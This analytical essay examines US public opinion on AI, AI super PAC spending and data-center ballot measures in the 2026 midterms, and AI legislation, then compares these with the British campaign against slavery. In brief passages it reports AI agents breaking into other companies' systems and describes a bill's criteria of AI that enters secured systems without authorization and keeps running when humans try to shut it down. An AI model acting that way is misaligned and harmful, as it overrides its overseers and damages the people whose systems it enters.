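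People who use AI can still sincerely worry about it. An accountant may use a chatbot because her manager expects it, and someone who enjoys today's chatbots can oppose building a superintelligence without contradiction. Someone can also think AI is good for them but bad for society, as a driver might think of cars. In the Ipsos poll, 50% said AI is good for them personally, even though most called it bad for society.

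The heavy use of AI shows that there is no strong norm against using it. People who think eating meat is wrong do not usually eat it every day, and they would expect like-minded friends to disapprove if they did. Few people expect disapproval when they ask a chatbot for a recipe.

Using AI might also weaken moral objections to it. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, a study of 589 Americans and 100 applications, found that people who had used an application were more accepting of it because they thought better of its moral qualities. But people who already approve of an application are more likely to try it. Nationally, concern has grown along with use. According to Pew Research Center, the share of US adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

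### How private opinion becomes visible

People can answer a poll without knowing what anyone else thinks, but to enforce a norm, they need to know that others agree with them and will say so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in 1978 by giving each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His crowd was deciding whether to riot, but the model also fits politicians deciding whether to speak out.

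Suppose 100 legislators all privately favor a limit on AI, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of colleagues have. This threshold is 0 for the first legislator, 1 for the second, and so on up to 99 for the last. The first speaks out alone, the second then joins, and those two are enough for the third. This continues until all 100 have spoken.

If the legislator with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first legislator would still speak, but everyone else would stay silent because they would all need to hear at least two colleagues first. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of speakers would fall from 100 to 1. A pollster would have found unanimous private support for the limit in both cases.

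The result also holds when the thresholds are less evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. As he widened the spread, the number who acted rose slowly to about 6, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed about 12.2. The basic model leaves out that real legislators change their thresholds when donors or party leaders push back. But it shows why opinion can look the same for years before many people suddenly speak out.

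The economist Timur Kuran explained why such changes surprise people. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he described preference falsification, in which people publicly express a view they don't hold because they fear the consequences of being honest. Many East Germans hid their contempt for the regime until the crowds of 1989 made it safer to show. They had seen one another comply and underestimated how many others felt the same way.

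Most Americans have little reason to hide their views on AI, and majorities tell pollsters they are worried. Preference falsification is more likely among people with something to lose, such as a Republican legislator who privately doubts Trump's policy. Ordinary voters may stay quiet because they expect resistance to fail. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed despite widespread resistance.

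Kuran's idea is easy to misuse, since anyone can claim that secret supporters agree with them. Researchers can test such claims with a list experiment. They give half of a sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one. They then ask each person only how many of the statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. A survey of congressional staff could use this method to measure hidden support for limiting AI.

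In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested how many committed people it takes to overturn a convention. They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, two members of a group saw the same photograph of a face, each typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched. After a group had settled on one name, confederates of the researchers began using another and stuck to it. The confederates won over most of the others when they made up at least about a quarter of the group, but failed when they made up less. In one trial, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

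Nobody in the experiment cared what to call a stranger's face, and everyone gained by matching the others. In national politics, many people have money or beliefs at stake in the old arrangement, and supporters of a new view also have to get it through a legislature. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the claim, which campaigners sometimes draw from it, that a quarter of a country can change its morals.

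The 26.5% of Americans who told the Wisconsin researchers that creating AI is wrong may not produce the tipping point Centola found, although their number appears large enough. Only 7% agreed strongly, and answering a survey takes far less commitment than repeating an unpopular view despite personal consequences. An equally large group thinks humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI, whereas Centola's confederates did not compete with a second committed minority.

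## From public opinion to votes and law

A worried majority cannot bind an AI company until legislators act, and legislators can sometimes win more votes by siding with the minority. Suppose 70% of a district's voters want stricter AI rules, but only 1% of them would change their vote over the issue. The other 30% want looser rules, and 5% of them would change their vote. A legislator who backs strict rules gains 0.7% of the district's voters and loses 1.5%.

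In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of whether public opinion affects policy. Public opinion had some effect in about three-quarters of the cases tested, and a substantial effect in at least a third. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public. Burstein later argued that such estimates are too high, because pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues and researchers can only study what pollsters ask about.

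A 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page had bleaker results. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. In their statistical model, the views of affluent people, at the 90th percentile of income, had a weight of 0.76, and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups had a weight of 0.56. The weight for people on a median income was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only 43% of the time.

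Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. When two groups agree this often, it is hard to separate their influence with a statistical model. Gilens and Page could answer that people have no power of their own if they win only when the rich happen to agree with them.

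That dispute may matter less than usual for AI, because affluent Americans don't seem to be the industry's allies. In a summer 2026 poll, 79% of voters with postgraduate degrees opposed data centers, compared with 37% of those with only a high school degree (Emerson College Polling, *Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026). Education is a rough guide to income, but the pattern suggests that resistance to AI rules comes mainly from organized interests. Those interests also have the easier task, because no US law yet limits how capable a model may be, so they only have to block new laws.

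### What AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, started a few months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules. Anthropic is one of Public First's main backers.

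Published totals for the two networks differ because they count different things. NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, or about $117 million together, but Public First supplied its own figure. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger total probably includes state races and advertising by affiliated nonprofits. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. The $250 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which accounts for most of it.

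Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million and Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic stipulated that its gifts must not be spent on elections, so some of that money should not appear in any election total.

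Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries, where few people vote and advertising can help an unknown candidate a lot. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending, of which $21.3 million, or about 42%, went to the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

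Bores had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, though people often describe his defeat as a victory for AI money. The industry kept him out of Congress, but not his position. The win also cost Leading the Future funding. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

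The networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The main exception came in the last weeks, when two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. (Some reports give $4.1 million, probably because they leave out late spending.) Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

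Leading the Future can still claim that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. These rates mostly reflect how safe the seats were. White found that crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

A candidate's party seems to have mattered more to voters than whether the candidate was friendly to the AI industry. Stan reports that most Republicans in close races lost, whichever AI network had supported them. In Alabama, for example, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he lost in November. If a candidate's position on AI had decided these races, Republicans supported by the pro-regulation network should have done better than the others. This is only a rough test, because few voters would have known who paid for an advertisement.

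The industry's spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after accepting the industry's help, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. The network could still get what it wants from them. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told reporters after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so the industry needs only 41 senators who prefer a weaker bill or none to block a stronger one.

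### What voters told the exit pollsters

In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. In the same poll, 76% opposed building a new data center in their own community, and two-thirds said AI will do society more harm than good.

Accounts differ on what the first question covered. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the combined 56% as a figure for "AI and data centers." If the question joined the two, someone angry about their electricity bill and someone afraid of human extinction would have given the same answer.

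CBS News published very similar findings, but they don't independently confirm NBC's, because both broadcasters were probably reporting the same interviews. According to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, the polling company SSRS ran the exit polls for a consortium of news organizations that included the major television networks.

Other polls found that hardly anyone put AI first. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. In May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026).

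Both results can be true, because the NBC question let voters name as many major factors as they liked. Nearly nine in ten also named the cost of living. The Cygnal and Navigator questions made voters choose a single issue. Together, the results suggest that AI was a secondary concern for many voters and the main one for very few. This may change. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced for the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in March but found it rising in importance faster than any other.

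### Data centers on the ballot

Voters could act on AI most directly through local measures on data centers. Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 contests on 3 November in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, and the side that wanted less development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

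Other counts run from "nearly 40" to 46. The highest came from trackers that were still waiting for results on election night. The counts probably also differ because some votes were on officials rather than rules. In Piqua, Ohio, for example, voters removed the mayor and two council members who had supported data centers. The direction is the same in every count, and the margins were large. Sunbury, Ohio, passed a ban on large facilities with 79% of the vote, and Perry, Ohio, passed restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

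Many of the measures are narrower than the headlines suggested. Five are full bans and twelve are partial ones. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the most common approach was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and that some measures last only 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that goes much further. For ten years, it bans data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

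The measures are nonetheless good evidence that public opinion can become law without help from party leaders. Citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of them, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The advocacy group Data Center Resistance told Capital B that tech companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. A campaigner has an incentive to exaggerate that ratio, but even a much smaller one would make the results impressive. People who care only a little about an issue still vote on it when it is on the ballot, so low salience hurts a campaign much less there than in Congress.

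### What drove the vote

The swing against the president's party best explains who won seats in Congress. That party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022. Early exit polls put Trump's approval at 38%, which CBS News described as on track to be the lowest for any president in a midterm. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, in which about four in ten voters wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump and just under two in ten wanted it to express support. Voters also disliked his tariffs and the war with Iran. Democrats would very likely have won the House even if AI had not come up in the campaign.

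AI may still have added to the swing. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The association remained after adjustment for party, ideology and demographics. But people who disliked Trump may have turned against data centers because he promoted them. A better test would compare the swing in counties with planned data centers to the swing in similar counties without them.

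The local measures passed in Republican areas as well as Democratic ones, so party can't explain them. Electricity bills are part of the explanation. WVXU's environment reporter said people in several Ohio communities told her they were already making hard choices about money and feared higher bills. But nationally, when the August survey asked people to explain their views of data centers in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a distrust of AI or its makers, and only 10% utility costs. Most of these are practical objections to the data centers themselves.

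Jobs and hacking worry more people than these figures suggest, but there is little evidence that either decided votes. In the October Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65% of it eliminating many jobs, The Pulse of NH reported. No exit poll appears to have measured whether people voted on these concerns. The timing also counts against hacking as the main cause, because opposition to data centers had already risen from 42% to 63% between December 2025 and Emerson's summer poll, when news of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers was only beginning to spread. Job fears fit the timing better. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard them from young union members in Michigan who worried about careers they had just begun.

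The evidence is weakest for a moral objection, partly because nobody measured how many people had one. Some of the 13% who distrusted AI wanted only better rules and proof of safety. But people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some of them were not persuaded when they heard that the same buildings run Netflix and GPS. People who talk like this want more than lower electricity bills. It is unknown how many people felt this way, or whether they would have voted differently if they hadn't.

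### What became law

Governments had adopted several restraints by December 2026, and legislators had proposed stronger ones.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Level | Effect on building stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | 3 | None directly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 3 | None directly |
| Illinois ban on AI therapy | In force since August 2025 | 4, for one use | None |
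| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | 2 | None that a company cannot abandon |
| Local data center measures | 27 approved in November 2026 | 1 to 4, depending on the measure | May move or delay some computing power |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | 3, with a level 4 emergency power | Only if an official used the power |
| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill | Proposed | 4 | Would pause advanced AI development |

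Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law a year after vetoing the stricter 2024 bill. It requires the developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, but it does not limit which models they can train.

New York's legislature went further at first. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law. They removed the prohibition, so a level 4 rule on release became a level 3 rule on disclosure before it took effect.

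Both states acted in 2025, before AI became prominent in elections. So legislators can pass level 3 rules when voters pay little attention to AI, if a few legislators care and the industry is divided. Anthropic, for example, endorsed the California bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, won a House seat in November, so legislators who write such laws may now have more influence in Washington.

The Illinois law comes closest to a moral limit. It forbids AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling. Americans told Friis and Riley that they found automating some occupations, including therapy, repugnant. But the law's supporters mostly talked about protecting patients from bad advice, so it may stem as much from worries about danger as from moral objection. The law also doesn't stop companies from building more powerful models.

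The White House accord of September 2026 also lets the companies set the pace of development. AP reported that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves open the possibility of regulation later. A company that broke its promises might face embarrassment or the president's anger, but no court could enforce the accord.

The local measures are binding in many places. Training and running frontier models takes enormous amounts of electricity, so a 25-megawatt cap rules out the largest sites. But Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts companies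 expected to bring into use by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the cap.

According to National Law Review, existing data centers face less competition and can charge higher rents where new ones become hard to build. Few campaigners can have wanted this effect, which would slow a new AI company more than one that already has its computers running. Bans had not substantially affected frontier AI by the end of 2026, but they could if many more places adopt them or if Ohio's campaigners succeed in prohibiting large data centers in the state constitution.

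### Plans for the next Congress

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would change far more. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

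The bill also tries to define superintelligence, which the coalition's declarations did not. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria: the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Inspectors could test for these, but current models already speed up some AI research, and AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Depending on how many criteria a system has to meet, the bill might ban something close to what companies already sell. Voters who like their chatbots might not welcome such a ban, though the bill's sponsors may.

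Support for the ban was limited even among people who worry about superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said some critics also objected to a pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek such an agreement, but American companies would have to stop first.

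The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, has better prospects and 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power could stop a company from building a particular system, but only if a political appointee decided to use it. Representative Lori Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues.

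Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so he would presumably veto a pause. He might sign audit rules that resemble his own accord.

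Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one because it would take work from their committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which aims to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

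The AI-related bill that had moved fastest by then dealt with electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would protect households from some of the energy costs of data centers and change how the federal government issues building permits. Congress seems readier to settle complaints about cost than any other complaints about AI.

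### Europe's delay

Passing a binding law would not end the argument about competition. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants, credit scoring and marking exams. Companies that sell such systems have to manage their risks, keep records and make sure a human can oversee them. The duties for most of these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026.

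Pressure to loosen the law began almost at once. In a September 2024 report, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. The following summer, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Most high-risk duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

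The duties were delayed partly over competitiveness and partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, so some delay was probably sensible. The EU also kept its duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who have to test for serious risks and reduce them. Still, the high-risk duties were level 3 rules, far milder than a limit on how capable a model may be, and they concerned matters on which Europeans broadly agree, such as fairness in hiring. Legislators postponed them anyway once enough people believed the duties were holding Europe back.

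The same amending law added a ban, starting 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. Almost everyone thinks these uses are wrong, and no government fears losing an economic race because its companies can't offer such systems.

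## The British campaign against the slave trade and slavery

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, although the trade was profitable and its competitors carried on. In 1833, Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape report that British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labor. People who think moral persuasion can defeat a rich industry cite British abolition more than any other case.

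### From disapproval to a committee

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons thought slavery was immoral by the mid-eighteenth century but did almost nothing about it. In 1772 a judge ruled that a master could not force a slave named James Somerset to leave England. After that, few people defended slavery on principle, but for another decade no sizable group asked Parliament to act against the trade.

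The historian Christopher Leslie Brown tried to explain this delay in *Moral Capital* (2006). In the Asterisk interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he describes a gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it. Brown thinks the American Revolution helped close the gap. British writers mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British merchants had sold them the slaves. Each side was trying to shift the blame, but the quarrel made slavery a test of national character. After Britain lost the war in 1783, opposing the slave trade became a way to earn moral credit, the "capital" in Brown's title.

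The campaign built on earlier work by Quakers, a small Protestant sect. They began with their own members, and by 1776 the Quakers of Philadelphia had forbidden members to own slaves. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker teacher there, published an attack on the slave trade in 1767, and John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, borrowed from it for his own attack in 1774. In 1783 Quakers petitioned Parliament and published a pamphlet warning that God would punish the whole nation for slavery.

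In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. The committee relied on two Anglicans in public because Anglicans seemed less threatening to the governing class. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence and, according to *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* (It Wisnae Us), traveled more than 35,000 miles around Britain. William Wilberforce, a member of Parliament and a friend of the prime minister, William Pitt, led the campaign in the Commons.

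The committee attacked the trade and left slavery itself for later. Its members expected that planters who could no longer buy replacements would treat their slaves better, and that slavery would eventually die out. They were wrong, but the narrower demand did not require Parliament to take away anyone's existing property.

### Petitions and sugar

In 1788 Parliament received 102 petitions against the slave trade, probably with more than 60,000 signatures. Manchester's petition had 10,639 names, over a fifth of the town's population, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. Parliament responded that summer with a law regulating conditions on slave ships, a level 3 rule on the scale of constraint.

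The committee then used the new rule against the trade. Clarkson drew up a plan of a slave ship, the *Brooks*, loaded as the law now allowed, with 16 inches of width for each person. The committee sent the plan to every member of both houses, according to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*, and distributed copies around the country. The plan made it clear that conditions on a slave ship were still horrifying under the new rule.

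A bill to abolish the trade nonetheless failed in 1791, by 163 votes to 88. The committee organized a second round of petitions, and in 1792 Parliament received 519 of them, with about 390,000 signatures. That was almost a fifth of all adult men, and more people than had voted in the last election. In April the Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually, by 1796. The House of Lords decided to hear its own evidence first, and the measure lapsed.

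Meanwhile, at least 300,000 people stopped buying sugar grown by slaves, and sales of sugar from India rose more than tenfold, according to *The abolitionist campaigns*. The boycott gave women, who could not vote, a way to take part. But it did little damage to the market for slave-grown sugar. Only about 3% of the population took part, and slave ships brought almost as many people to the Americas in the 1790s as in the record decade before.

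### A ban disguised as a war measure

The French Revolution then made reform look dangerous. Few British abolitionists wanted a republic, but British republicans supported abolition, which made conservatives suspicious. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, while it was at war with Britain. Pitt's government suppressed radical societies and banned large political meetings. Wilberforce kept introducing bills, and one failed by four votes in 1796.

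The campaign also had popular enemies. In a letter that Petley (2015) quotes, Admiral Horatio Nelson promised a Jamaican planter that he would speak out against "the damnable and cursed doctrine of Wilberforce and his hypocritical allies". Nelson died at Trafalgar in October 1805. The British victory there probably helped the abolitionists, because it left France and Spain unable to threaten Britain at sea. Napoleon had restored slavery in 1802, so opposing slavery no longer seemed French.

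Pitt died in January 1806. He had supported abolition but had never made it government policy, and the coalition that replaced him was willing to. In May 1806, Parliament stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies and to territory captured from France. Ministers presented this as a way to win the war, since Britain would probably have to return the captured islands and had no reason to supply them with labor for the enemy.

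Kaufmann and Pape think this argument fooled no one, but it may not have needed to. It gave members of Parliament who cared only about defeating France a reason to vote for the bill. In February 1807 the government asked for a complete ban, and the Commons supported it by 283 votes to 16. The ban was a level 4 limit on an entire trade, adopted 20 years after the committee first met.

### Sixty years at sea

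The ban applied only to British subjects and ports. Britain hoped other countries would follow, and most promised to end the trade, but few tried hard to enforce the promise. In 1817 a British court ruled that the Royal Navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. According to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), slave traders could evade the treaties Britain signed by changing flags or falsifying papers.

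Sullivan reports in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* that the navy's West Africa Squadron captured 1,600 slave ships and freed 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860. But the patrols did not come close to ending the trade. Slave ships carried about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone.

Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1831, but the trade grew. In 1850 the British navy entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and enforced it. Kaufmann and Pape give British coercion most of the credit. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that force worked in 1850 because Brazil's government had become strong enough to enforce a ban and its leaders had decided that doing so was in their interest. Both explanations are probably needed, since two decades of British pressure had failed before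 Brazil changed. Cuba, the last large market, banned imports in 1867.

### Emancipation and the £20 million

By the early 1820s it was clear that ending the trade had not improved the treatment of slaves in the British colonies. In 1823 the abolitionists began a second campaign, to free them. By 1831 a national society had 1,300 local branches.

The slaves also made slavery harder to defend. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands rose up in Jamaica. Planters' militias killed hundreds of people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, whose missionaries they blamed for the uprising. British Methodists and Baptists could now see the planters as persecutors of their own faith.

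The Reform Act of 1832 then gave the vote to many middle-class men. Abolitionists published lists of candidates who had promised to support emancipation, and between 140 and 200 of those candidates won seats. In May 1833 Parliament received 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. It passed the Slavery Abolition Act that summer.

The act gave slave owners £20 million and gave the slaves nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the payment at about 5% of a year's gross domestic product. The act also turned more than 800,000 slaves into "apprentices", who had to keep working for their former owners for several years. Abolitionists argued that the country had paid for the slaves' freedom but they were still not free, and another round of petitions ended apprenticeship in 1838.

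Most abolitionists opposed paying the slave owners because they denied that anyone could own a person. Parliament approved the payment mainly because its members belonged to the propertied classes and feared setting a precedent. Marginal Revolution calls compensation the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. That claim can't be proven, but given who sat in Parliament, a bill that paid the owners nothing would probably have failed or taken much longer to pass.

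### Did slavery end because it had stopped paying?

If slavery was already losing money, its abolition is weak evidence of the power of moral argument. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made two claims in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). First, profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's industrial revolution. Second, by the nineteenth century the sugar colonies were in decline and British capitalism no longer depended on them, so Parliament could act on moral objections to slavery with little economic loss.

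In *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) disputed the second claim. He argued that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807 and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. Much of the evidence against a decline concerns the size of the business just before the ban. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807, and the output of the sugar colonies in the Americas reached a record in 1805.

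After a decade of debate, the New York Review of Books judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's argument. Kaufmann and Pape call the theory of decline discredited. A minority of historians, including Selwyn Carrington, still think the colonies had been declining since the American Revolution. The theory also remains popular. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, says a general consensus has evolved this century that Britain acted for economic reasons.

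Recent work gives more support to Williams's first claim. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth compared parts of Britain with more and less wealth from slavery. To isolate the effect of that wealth, they used chance differences in weather, which lengthened some voyages, killed more of the slaves on board and left the traders poorer. They estimate that slavery raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of economic growth. Other economic historians think slavery's contribution was small.

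Slavery could also have been profitable for planters but unnecessary for the country. Wright (2020) argues that British industry had depended on slavery earlier but no longer needed it by the nineteenth century. This part of Williams's argument is compatible with Drescher's figures. It would help explain why few manufacturers defended the planters, but not why anyone campaigned against them.

Williams's account fits 1833 better than 1807. By the time of emancipation, the British West Indies supplied a smaller share of the world's sugar, because their output had barely grown while their rivals' output expanded. But the 1807 ban had caused much of that relative decline, since the rivals could still import slaves.

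### What it cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort cost Britain an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid in the late twentieth century, gave about 1%. They reached their figure by adding up several kinds of loss:

| Source of loss | Yearly average, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
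| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Payment to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders.

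The patrols and the payment to owners, which people usually have in mind when they praise Britain's sacrifice, together cost only 0.14% a year. Most of the remaining cost is business that Britons lost by no longer trading slaves and importing them into the colonies. That loss is much harder to measure, because a merchant who gave up slaving could invest in something else, and his new profits should be subtracted from it. The article gives a result for each item without the workings, so readers can't check how it accounts for those profits, and the true cost may well have been lower.

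Their estimate of about 5,000 British deaths, mainly from disease, includes soldiers and officials in West Africa as well as sailors. Sullivan counts more than 1,500 deaths among naval personnel. The historian Alan Lester describes how newspapers began to quote the article in arguments about whether Britain should be proud of its past. A reader who sees only the headline figure could easily think the government spent nearly 2% of national income on freeing slaves.

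Even so, Britain clearly lost some money by acting on its principles, and the public knew it. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield told Parliament that they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade to end.

### A minority with the deciding votes

The people most willing to make sacrifices for the campaign were Dissenters, Protestants such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers who worshipped outside the Church of England. Kaufmann and Pape think they were moved partly by concern for Africans and partly by a wish to reform their own country. Dissenters had to pay tithes to a church they rejected, and the law kept them out of universities and many offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as one corrupt system, and feared that God would punish England for tolerating it.

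Dissenters were never close to a majority. The three largest groups made up about 6% of English adults in the mid-1830s. But many Dissenters were middle-class men who gained the vote in 1832, and Dissenters then made up an estimated 21% of the electorate. In elections between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties were 4 to 16 percentage points apart, so either could lose power by offending Dissenters.

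In 1841 a Whig government proposed to cut the duties that protected British sugar from cheaper sugar grown by slaves abroad. Thirty-three of its own members deserted it over the issue, and the government fell. Dissenters generally favored free trade and would have paid less for sugar, but most of them put opposition to slavery first, which is a stronger commitment than most majorities have to an issue.

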